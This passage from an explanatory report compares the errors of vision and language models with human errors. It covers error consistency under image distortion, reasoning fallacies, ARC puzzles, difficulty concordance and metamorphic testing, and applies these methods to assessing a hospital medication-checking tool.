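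This implies that Imagen's result can be explained without generative training, and that part of the gap between people and models comes from a difference in the visual input they receive. The people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing remove much of the fine detail from such a brief view, whereas the model gets every pixel. Wolff and colleagues tested this explanation by filtering the pictures to match measured human sensitivity to detail at that viewing time. Kappa was 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur.

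Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level, and equal accuracies allow a higher kappa. On average, this effect looks too small to explain the rise, since accuracies of 72% and 78% would still allow a kappa of up to 0.84, but it may matter more for particular distortions. The cause of the remaining gap, from 0.37 to 0.43, is unknown.

The blur result also shows why assessors should not aim for a high kappa. The model's errors became more human-like partly because it made more of them. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible kappa with these people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. If a hospital's tool can read tiny print that pharmacists can't, its errors will look less human, but the hospital should not blur the labels to change that.

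### Mild and severe distortion

An average over many image sets combines pictures that look almost normal with pictures that nobody can recognise. To separate them, Xu and colleagues sorted the images from the 2021 study by how hard people found them. For each distortion, they converted people's accuracies into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculated:

difficulty score = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

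Suppose people typically score 95% on normal pictures and 80% on blurred ones, and the standard deviation for normal pictures is 0.5. The difficulty score is (1.39 − 2.94) ÷ 0.5 = −3.1. If a certain amount of noise also gives −3.1, a tester can treat the blurred and noisy pictures as equally hard when comparing models, even though they look different.

The scores fell into four groups: normal or nearly normal, mildly distorted, severely distorted, and so distorted that people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of their comparison of models because errors in that group are uninformative. For the mild and severe groups, they measured agreement by both error consistency and misclassification agreement, and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

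Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, and under severe distortion the reverse was true. The paper's introduction states these results the other way round, but its abstract and the statistical tests in its results support the order given here. Models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, did well under both conditions. These were classifiers, not the vision-language models that write answers. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

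The result for mild distortion matters most to someone assessing a transformer, because transformers were often more accurate than the other models on normal pictures but made the least human-like errors when the pictures were slightly distorted. The cause is uncertain because the models differed in training as well as design, and the transformer group included EfficientNet, which engineers normally class as a convolutional network.

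The hospital should report results separately for different degrees of difficulty, because a tool might share most of its errors with pharmacists on slightly dim labels and hardly any on badly creased ones. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on severe blur and noise, and no one could have predicted this from their results for mild distortion.

### Errors in describing pictures

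Choosing one of 16 labels is a much narrower task than describing a scene. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) examined descriptions by nine models from 2017 to 2025, four of them older captioning programs and five general vision-language models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The models described 100 everyday photographs and 100 film scenes with complicated social behaviour. Twenty people also described each picture, and another 50 voted for the best human description, which became the standard for judging all the other descriptions.

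They then sorted the errors into five types:

| Type of error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model misses a relevant object | The 2017 model missed a flashlight |
| Recognition | The model detects an object but misidentifies it | Gemini took a lamp for a second gun |
| Hallucination | The model describes an object that isn't there | The 2017 model added a frisbee |
| Scene understanding | The model recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | Gemini recognised a hospital ward but didn't mention it |
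| Spatial dependence | The model relies on different parts of the picture from people | The 2017 model relied on different regions of a film scene |

The older programs did far worse on the film scenes than on the everyday photographs, and their descriptions of the film scenes were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones. The five newer models did about equally well on both sets and came close to the best human descriptions. The first four types of error had almost disappeared. The newer models also did well on 100 private pictures that had never been online, so they are unlikely to have simply memorised the film scenes.

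Spatial dependence errors remained. To measure them, Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of a picture at a time and checked how much the description changed. If covering the left side changed people's descriptions most but covering the right side changed the model's most, the two had relied on different regions. These errors also lowered the quality of descriptions least. Average similarity to the best human description was 0.71 for pictures without errors, 0.56 for those with spatial dependence errors and 0.38 for those with hallucinations. Even so, a model that uses the wrong part of a picture may give a good answer only as long as that part matches the rest. For example, a tool that recognises paracetamol by the colour of the box works only until the manufacturer changes the colour.

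These findings have several limitations. Each picture had only three covered versions, so the comparison of regions rests on three values per picture, which chance can easily distort. For the newer models, the researchers looked for missed objects only where a model's description differed from people's, and they identified them partly by questioning the model. The instructions asked for one sentence without irrelevant objects, which left few opportunities to invent something. Murlidaran and Eckstein cite other work in which vision-language models had trouble with counting, orientation and spatial relations. To read a medication label, the tool must find a small number and read it exactly, and a good one-sentence summary of a film scene is little evidence that it can. Two hundred pictures are also far too few to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

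### What 200-millisecond images can tell an assessor

In the 2021 experiments, people sat in a darkened room and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise that interrupted further processing. They then picked one of 16 categories. The short view, about as long as a single glance before the eyes move, was chosen to make the task more like that of a network that processes a picture once.

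These conditions make it possible to attribute errors to vision rather than to boredom or poor eyesight. An assessor can use the results to identify distortions that affect a type of model more than they affect people, and include them in a test of the product. If a model's accuracy falls sharply when the picture is rotated, the hospital should test it on labels photographed at odd angles.

The kappas do not transfer to a hospital ward, where a pharmacist can hold a box up to the light and read it twice. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better still with more time. Wolff and colleagues explain that longer views are hard to study by the same method because people make fewer errors, more of those errors are random lapses, and their eyes move around the picture, so reasoning begins to play a part. The altered pictures also include silhouettes and inverted colours, which few medicine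 labels resemble. A model could still fail on a kind of damage that nobody tested, and only a robustness proof could rule that out, for the alterations it covers.

The hospital therefore needs its own comparison. Pharmacists and the tool should read the same photographs from the wards, with the pharmacists working at normal speed and without seeing the tool's answers. The assessor should record the value each of them read and whether it was right, so that the hospital can rank the misreadings by harm.

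A random sample of ordinary labels will probably produce too few errors for this comparison. Suppose the tool and a pharmacist each read 99% of 1,000 labels correctly, which leaves ten errors each. Kappa is 0.29 if they share three errors and 0.19 if they share two, so one label changes it by 0.10. The assessor can add dim, creased and curved labels until both make enough errors to compare, but the error rates from that harder set will not apply to the ward. With either set, the report should give the four counts behind each kappa, including the number of labels that both misread.

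## Comparing reasoning errors with people's

Even if the hospital's tool reads every label correctly, it still has to calculate the daily dose and apply the right limit. A tester could mark the tool's and a pharmacist's decisions as right or wrong and calculate their error consistency, as with pictures. But these marks don't show how either one reached a wrong decision, and how they reached it affects what else they will get wrong.

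Take the earlier order for two 500 mg tablets six times a day, a total of 6,000 mg against a limit of 4,000 mg. At least three faulty methods lead to the same wrong decision:

| Faulty method | Calculated dose | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the number of tablets | 500 × 6 = 3,000 mg | Allowed |
| Ignore the number of doses | 2 × 500 = 1,000 mg | Allowed |
| Read "six times a day" as "every six hours" | 2 × 500 × 4 = 4,000 mg | Allowed |

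A tool that ignores the number of tablets will miscalculate every order for more than one tablet, while a tool that confuses "six times a day" with "every six hours" will handle most orders correctly. A pharmacist in a hurry might also confuse the two phrases and miss the error in her review.

To compare the content of wrong answers, researchers can either predict which wrong answer people tend to give and count how often a model gives it, or start from a wrong answer and work back to a rule that produces it.

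### Belief, plausibility and probable words

One prediction comes from a well-documented weakness in human reasoning. People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter influences answers that should depend only on logical form. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. Many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. Far fewer accept the conclusion if "are professors" replaces "write essays" throughout the argument. Both arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, since the readers who write essays might not include any students.

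In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and several models, including GPT-3.5, newly written problems of this kind. Both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. Individual arguments that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, even after the researchers controlled for believability and validity.

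They also used a card puzzle that psychologists have studied for over 50 years. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but people often choose the D and the 3. People do better when the rule is about drinking age and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The models also tended to do better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models. On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had little effect on the accuracy of either people or the models.

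Selecting each token by its probability further biases a language model toward familiar answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes how this affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as deciphering text in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. One correct answer was "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on." Changing one letter would turn "thanking" into the more likely "thinking", so the item tests whether a model deciphers the letters or writes a probable sentence. On another item, GPT-4 answered with a well-known saying, "We are what we repeatedly do." Its answers also contained words such as "decryption" and "code breaker" when the correct text had nothing to do with codes. The instructions had mentioned a cipher, which made related words more probable.

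A person might well misread "thanking" as "thinking", but would be unlikely to add a code breaker. The medication tool could make either kind of error. It might report an uncommon tablet strength as the usual one, or copy a number from its instructions into the dose.

Both studies used models that are now old, but later work has found related effects in newer ones. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested whether plausibility can override grammar. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" fits what readers already know about cats and dogs. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure, but a reader who relies on what mailmen usually do will get it wrong. The researchers made the sentences harder by nesting up to six clauses inside one another. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on basic questions about who did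 what:

| | Plausible sentences | Implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One nested clause, no reasoning steps | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Six nested clauses, no reasoning steps | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| Six nested clauses, with reasoning steps | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning steps, the model depended more on plausibility as the grammar became harder. With them, the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences almost disappeared. But reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model more on the plausible sentences. Plausibility could also lower accuracy. When asked what an action had led to, models without reasoning steps were right on 14.8% of plausible sentences and 20.4% of implausible ones.

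It is unclear whether people share this weakness. The human comparison had only 24 volunteers, three for each of eight sentences. Plausibility helped them at two depths, hurt them at one and made no difference at another, a mixed result that might be noise.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested a much larger group of people, giving 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with a word missing. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models did well on this. When the soup was on the table instead, the better answer was "colder", but both often chose "warmer". People averaged 71% over all the stories. The researchers also took another group of people and repeated the questions they had answered incorrectly. Many made the same mistake again, so inattention doesn't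 fully explain the errors.

A word that should make no difference could change people's answers. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew. Some of these answers may be sensible readings of a very short story, because someone who turns on a stove near a stew probably means to heat it. A medication order leaves less room for that kind of interpretation. An order to start paracetamol and stop co-codamol may be safe, but changing "stop" to "continue" could put the dose over the limit, because co-codamol also contains paracetamol.

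The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and they avoided mistakes that people often made. Gemma-4-12B matched people's results best but scored only 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off some of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to each other. This required changing a model's internal workings, which they could not do with GPT-5.2. Switching off heads that responded to particular objects, such as a painting or a mountain, reduced the resemblance to people more than switching off heads that responded to relations such as "north of". This suggests that the weaker models resembled people because they relied on familiar content.

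### Predicting fallacies from a theory

Content effects predict roughly when people will make reasoning errors. The erotetic theory of reasoning, which the philosophers Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas proposed in 2013, also predicts which wrong conclusion they will draw. "Erotetic" means "concerning questions". According to the theory, people treat one premise as if it raised a question and the next as the strongest possible answer to it.

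*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a card game. The first premise is that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In earlier experiments, about 60% of people wrongly answered yes. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question about which possibility is true, the one with the ace and king or the one with the queen and jack. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so they take that possibility as the answer and drop the other. Mary has an ace in the possibility that remains, so they conclude that she has one. But Sally could hold a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. A person who asks whether Sally could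 have a king in that case reconsiders the discarded possibility and sees that the conclusion doesn't follow. The theory holds that people who ask enough questions of this kind will reason correctly.

The same pattern could occur in a hospital. Suppose a patient takes either aspirin and a stomach tablet, or warfarin and a heart tablet, and a nurse finds the stomach tablet in the patient's bag. This doesn't rule out warfarin, because a patient on warfarin might take a stomach tablet too. But the nurse could easily conclude that the patient takes aspirin and not warfarin, and missing the warfarin could be dangerous.

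Experiments give the theory some support. *Illusory inferences*, by Mascarenhas and Koralus, reports four experiments in which premises containing "some" led people to fallacies much like those produced by "or". Koralus and Vincent Wang-Maścianica then applied the theory to language models in *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), giving 61 problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The theory's predictions fitted the larger models better, but all three models came from one company.

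Richardson and colleagues extended the test to 38 models from many developers. Their software combined and altered known problems until it had 383 for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They set these in invented worlds to limit the influence of belief and memorised answers. One prompt, for instance, comes from an alchemist whose cosmic dust might be "transmuting" or "immortality-granting". Each prompt asked what followed, if anything, and stated that possibly nothing did. A program checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and another whether the theory predicted it. The researchers then calculated:

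fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

If a model gives 200 wrong answers and the theory predicts 60 of them, its fallacy rate is 30%.

Stronger models tended to have higher fallacy rates. Richardson and colleagues measured strength by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rank correlation (ρ) between these ratings and the fallacy rate was 0.36 (p = 0.027), on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A model's strength therefore accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the fallacy-rate ranking (0.36²). Among the 19 models with estimates of the computing power used in training, the correlation between computing power and fallacy rate was 0.49.

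A model's strength, as rated on general use, did not correlate with how often it gave valid conclusions on these problems (ρ = −0.04). The models did so 40.6% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. The test included only problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, so the result doesn't rule out that stronger models are better at logic in general.

A model can also have a higher fallacy rate without committing more human fallacies. If one model gives 200 wrong answers and another gives 100, and the theory predicts 40 in each case, their fallacy rates are 20% and 40%, even though both commit the same number of predicted fallacies. In the study, the number of predicted fallacies did not correlate significantly with model strength. The researchers compared the models with the theory's predictions and did not give the 383 problems to people, so "human-like"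 here means only that an error matches what the theory predicts people would get wrong.

The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the researchers limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of intermediate steps. Current models with a higher token limit may do much better. The study supports a weak trend among the models of that time, on problems designed to mislead people.

### Changing the order of the premises

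The order of the premises can affect human reasoning, even though it makes no difference to what logically follows. If people hear that Sally has a king before they hear the two possibilities, no later premise seems to pick one of them, so according to the theory they are less likely to discard the possibility with the queen.

Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises and counted how many fallacies turned into correct answers. The share ranged from 20% to 88%, and was 68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

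An assessor can run the same test on the medication tool by listing a patient's medicines in a different order and checking whether the decision changes. Some answers will change even when the order stays the same, because the model samples its tokens. The assessor should therefore repeat the original version too and count how many answers change. If reordering changes more answers than repetition does, this shows that the tool depends on the order of the medicines, which should be irrelevant. The assessor can detect this without knowing the right answer.

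### Reconstructing the rule behind a wrong answer

Most tasks have no theory that predicts people's mistakes. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, instead started from wrong answers and worked back to rules that could have produced them. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The solver builds the answer cell by cell and can be wrong in a huge number of ways, so the errors reveal more than those on a multiple-choice test, whose designer decides in advance which errors are possible.

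In one puzzle, the odd shape out should become red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. People who gave this answer may have settled on a simple rule without checking it against every example.

To find such rules automatically, LeGris and colleagues began with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They showed a language model this program and a wrong answer, and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They collected 15 attempts for each wrong answer, ran the edited programs, and kept those whose output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two cells to differ on larger grids. Because of this check, the method can tolerate poor guesses from the language model.

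A matching program shows a rule that could have led to the answer, but the solver may have reached it some other way. Different programs often produce the same grid. The medication tool would have the same problem with an order for two 500 mg tablets twice a day. Ignoring the number of tablets and ignoring the number of doses both give 1,000 mg, so the result doesn't identify the error. An order for three tablets twice a day would distinguish the two errors, because the first would give 1,000 mg and the second 1,500 mg.

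The human answers came from an existing collection with over 1,700 participants. The researchers removed blank grids, copies of the examples, and answers only a cell or two away from correct, many of which were probably misplaced clicks. The comparison therefore concerns mistaken rules and largely excludes slips. The researchers also tested two reasoning models with openly available parameters, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort.

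| | Accuracy | Extra shortening of the rule (percentage points) | Errors that used the wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6 | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3 | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3 | 42.6% |

The models' figures for shortening and wrong attributes cover only 56 puzzles that people and models both got wrong at least once. The figures for people cover a wider set of puzzles, so small differences between people and models mean little.

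Both people and models oversimplified. The programs behind their wrong answers were shorter than the correct ones, often because a fixed choice replaced a calculation. The editing method could shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also used it to reproduce correct answers and subtracted the shortening this caused. The table gives the shortening that remained. GPT-OSS-120B simplified more at lower reasoning effort.

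The most common error for both people and models was choosing the wrong attribute, such as an object's position when the rule depended on its rarity. In the medication tool, this might mean choosing the dose limit by the ward's name instead of the patient's age. Most patients on a children's ward are children, so the faulty rule would usually work.

About 21% of the human errors that the method could explain came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. The figure was 40% for Qwen3.5-27B and 20% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. In a few cases, the rule fitted every example but still gave an answer that counted as wrong. Such a rule is arguably as good as the official one, and the puzzle may be flawed.

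The more accurate models' errors were also hard to tell from people's. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had made an error, using the changes to the program. Given a person's error and a model's error from the same puzzle, the classifiers would correctly identify which was which 57% to 63% of the time for the two most accurate configurations, which is not reliably better than guessing. For the weaker configurations, they would do so 68% to 77% of the time. However, models more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

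People and models nevertheless tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. Similarly, different vision networks share more errors with one another than with people. However, three of the six pairs of configurations compare GPT-OSS-120B with itself at a different effort level, so the top of the range may overstate the agreement between different models. LeGris and colleagues also didn't compare the 0.30 to 0.34 with the correlation between two groups of people, which would show how much of the gap is noise.

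The study has other limits. The method explained about half of people's errors and 51% to 63% of the models'. It probably missed errors that make a rule more complicated, because the edits could not add lines. The 56 shared puzzles yielded only 144 human errors and between 112 and 221 from each model configuration. Language models from one company's family both proposed the programs and sorted the errors into types. In a test with known errors, the whole procedure assigned the right type about 76% of the time. Neither reasoning model was at the frontier. Frontier systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles, and the few errors they still make could be of a different kind.

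### Alien or human-like errors

Schneier and Sanders describe model errors as unlike human ones, and the cipher answers about code breakers fit that description. However, the studies of content effects, fallacies and oversimplified rules suggest that models increasingly fail in human-like ways. Much of this disagreement disappears when we separate the type of error from the items on which it occurs.

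A person and a model can make the same types of error equally often, but mostly on different problems. Suppose each attempts the same 100 problems and misses 20, 12 by choosing the wrong attribute and eight by leaving out a step. If only four of those problems are missed by both, the overlap is what chance would produce (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), and their error consistency is 0. The person would correctly answer 16 of the 20 problems the model misses.

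The ARC results look like a milder version of this, with similar types of error and weak agreement on which puzzles are hard. The fallacy study measured only the type of error, so it can't show whether a stronger model and a particular person would fail on the same problems.

Lampinen and colleagues, and Studdiford and Lupyan, found that when items had familiar content, those that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too. Agreement was lower on ARC grids, perhaps because they contain no familiar objects or beliefs, although no study has tested this directly. The effect of model strength is also uncertain. In one study, predicted fallacies made up a larger share of stronger models' errors, while in another, stronger models avoided common human mistakes. These findings are compatible, because a model can make far fewer errors than people while most of its remaining errors are ones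 people also make. But the findings come from different models and tasks, and nobody has yet measured both the number and the type of errors on one set of problems with current frontier models.

### Consequences for testing and review

If a tool's errors are unlike people's, a pharmacist who works out the dose herself will catch many of them, but she can't choose which orders to check by how hard they seem to her. The hospital therefore needs to test a random sample of orders, including ones everyone considers easy.

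If the errors are human-like, the assessor can anticipate them. Psychologists have documented human fallacies for decades, and the assessor can write medication orders that test for each one. But the pharmacist may find the same faulty arguments convincing. In the example with 100 problems, she would correctly solve 16 of the 20 that the tool gets wrong if she worked alone. If she read the tool's explanation first and it persuaded her half the time, she would solve only eight. She should therefore calculate the dose before she sees the tool's answer, at least for the drugs that could do the most harm.

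When the tool and people make similar types of error but on different items, both precautions apply. Training can teach the pharmacist what the tool's errors look like, but she can't work out which orders contain them from which orders she finds difficult.

The assessor should also have the tool report the strength, number of tablets, number of doses and limit that it used, along with its decision. The tester can list likely faulty methods and choose orders for which they would give different results. If the tool gives 3,000 mg for the order at the start of this section, it may have ignored the number of tablets, which the tester can check with other orders for two or three tablets. The pharmacists should work through the same orders and record these values too. If the tool and several pharmacists all arrive at 4,000 mg, a second pharmacist may well repeat the mistake, so the hospital would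 do better to ban the phrase "six times a day" and have doctors write the times of the doses.

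## Testing whether difficulty, wording and confidence predict errors

A pharmacist who reviews 1,000 orders a day can't check every one with the same care, so she needs to know which of the tool's answers are likely to be wrong. It would help her if there were a range of easy orders on which the tool practically never failed, if it gave the same answer however a doctor worded an order, and if it showed low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. An assessor can test for all three before the hospital relies on any of them.

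### Sorting cases by how hard people find them

To look for a safe range of difficulty, the assessor needs items that people have already attempted. The assessor sorts them into bands by the share of people who got each one right, then plots the model's success rate in each band. Overall accuracy can't replace this plot because it doesn't show which items the model gets wrong. If a tool gets 80 of 100 medication orders right and fails only on the 20 that pharmacists find hardest, they can concentrate on those 20. If another tool also gets 80 right but fails one order in five in every band, they have to check every order.

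*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) measures difficulty concordance, the match between difficulty for humans and for the model, by how closely the model's success follows a step, with every item right up to some level of difficulty and every item wrong beyond it. Correlation is a less demanding measure, because a model whose success falls steadily from 90% on the easiest items to 10% on the hardest correlates strongly with human difficulty but has no range of difficulty in which anyone can trust it.

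They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming text or data. For most tasks they picked a simple measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum, and used a survey to convert it into the percentage of people expected to fail. They gave the models every item in 15 wordings and classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and replies that didn't address the question.

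Success fell as difficulty rose, but almost no range of difficulty was safe. None of Meta's LLaMA models answered 60% of items correctly, even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. Model errors and human oversights were both rare enough to leave a safe range only for easy sums and, across a wider range of difficulty, for anagrams, which are simple to check.

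These results are now dated, and the study left out reasoning models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published examples from four newer systems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, unscrambled 19 letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They picked the examples to show that such failures still happened, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

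Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had predicted in 2022 that the mismatch might diminish over time, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. A set of Dutch word puzzles allows a more recent check. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, tested models on 200 puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word. "Advocaat", for example, is the answer to clues about a football coach, a drink and a profession. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle. The table gives the models' success rates, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026:

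| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 31.8% | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 45.4% | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 62.6% | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.1% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

With maximum reasoning, Sol made about 22 errors in 200 puzzles, and about 12 of them were among the 43 puzzles that nobody had solved. If the errors had been spread evenly, about five would have been in that group. A reviewer who checked only those 43 puzzles would find roughly half of the errors. But Sol failed on almost 1 in 20 of the puzzles that all three people solved, and the hospital tolerates only 1 in 1,000 dangerous misses.

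Three people give only a rough measure of difficulty. If half of all Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, there is a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) that all three people will solve it and so place it in the easiest band. Some of Sol's "easy" failures may therefore have been on moderately hard puzzles. A hospital that wants to identify a safe range needs more than three pharmacists per order.

### Does longer reasoning weaken the link?

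Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found signs that the longer a model reasons, the less the problems it finds hard match those that people find hard. They used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores calculated from students' results. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a language model's success from its internal activity before the language model writes anything. The difficulty predicted by the probe had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with difficulty for students when GPT-OSS-20B used little reasoning, and about 0.45 at the highest reasoning setting.

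The comparison across settings covers one small model, and the 0.65 and 0.45 describe the probe's predictions, not the model's measured failures. Some of the decline may also result from improvement, because a model that solves nearly everything has few failures to compare.

Other evidence suggests that reasoning strengthens the link between difficulty and errors. On the Dutch puzzles, Sol's error rate without reasoning was 4.2 times as high in the hardest band as in the easiest. With maximum reasoning, it was 5.9 times as high. Each band had only about 50 puzzles, so the increase could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a weaker link. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on deliberately obscured computer code. Reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as people, although the correlations were only about 0.24 to 0.30. Models specialised for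 code and ordinary instruction-following models showed no significant correlation. The assessor should therefore repeat the test by difficulty whenever the supplier changes the reasoning setting.

### Errors that only look random

More than half of Sol's errors on the Dutch puzzles were on about a fifth of the items, which contradicts Schneier and Sanders's description of model errors as seemingly random and evenly spread. Some errors on easy items also follow a pattern, but people would not expect that pattern from their own mistakes.

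*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with people on word puzzles with spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them over 92% of the time, even though the words were clearly in their vocabulary. Models also agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard (an average rank correlation of 0.46) more than any of them agreed with people. The two kinds of agreement are measured in different units, so the comparison is rough, but the ARC puzzles showed a similar gap. Different models keep making errors on the same items, so the errors are not random.

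Models can also fail on familiar problems after someone removes the difficulty. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles so that each answer became obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can all end up maroon, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

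Every model did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. For 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer that was almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

Malek and colleagues tested whether the models could handle the easy logic by moving 64 of the easy puzzles to new settings, with football fans in place of chameleons. All the models did better on these, including o1, which rose from 50% to 59%, so resemblance to a famous puzzle caused at least some of the failures. The effect may be shrinking, since o3 did about as well on the easy versions of the same 64 puzzles (75%) as on the originals (73%).

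Medicine also has well-known cases that can be altered for testing. Many warnings concern patients who take paracetamol together with co-codamol, which also contains paracetamol. In an order for both, the assessor can replace the co-codamol with plain codeine, which contains no paracetamol, and check whether the tool still adds a second paracetamol dose to the total.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) provides two measures that summarise these mismatches. Both rank items by how hard people find them. The savant rate is the share of the hardest third that more than 90% of models solve, and the brittleness rate is the share of the easiest third that fewer than half of models solve. The assessor can apply these measures to a single tool by running it many times on each order and counting runs instead of models.

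If human difficulty is a poor guide to a model's errors, the assessor can try to predict them from what each item requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method in which a language model rates the demands of each test item on a set of general scales, using written rubrics that define the levels. Testers run the system on the rated items and train a simple predictor to estimate its chance of success from the ratings. They can then rate new items and predict the results. The researchers report that this worked better than predictors based on the text alone, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. For medication orders, the ratings might cover the number of calculations, the rarity of the drug and the legibility of the label. The hospital would still have to check the predictions against real orders, because a predictor can only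 use the demands that someone thought to rate.

### Changing the wording of an order

Metamorphic testing checks a system without an answer key. The tester changes an input so that the right answer must stay the same, or must change in a known way, and compares the two outputs. For example, a tester might reorder a patient's list of medicines, which should not change the right answer.

Take an order for two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three times a day. The hospital's tool might respond to it and to three variants like this (the outputs are invented):

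| Order | What must happen | Tool's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 3,000 mg, allowed | |
| "1 g every eight hours" | Same dose | 3,000 mg, allowed | Pass |
| Original, plus a note that the patient's daughter takes one 250 mg tablet twice a day | Same dose | 3,500 mg, allowed | Fail |
| Four tablets instead of two | Twice the dose | 6,000 mg, not allowed | Pass |

In the failed test, the tool added the daughter's 500 mg to the patient's dose. The decision didn't change, so a tester who looked only at decisions would have missed the error. With a larger dose, the same fault could block a safe order. As in the reordering test, the tester should also run the original several times.

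A tool can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. If it used a limit of 5,000 mg instead of 4,000 mg, it would give the right decision for every order in the table but would also allow 4,500 mg. Metamorphic tests only find inconsistencies, so the hospital still needs some orders with known answers.

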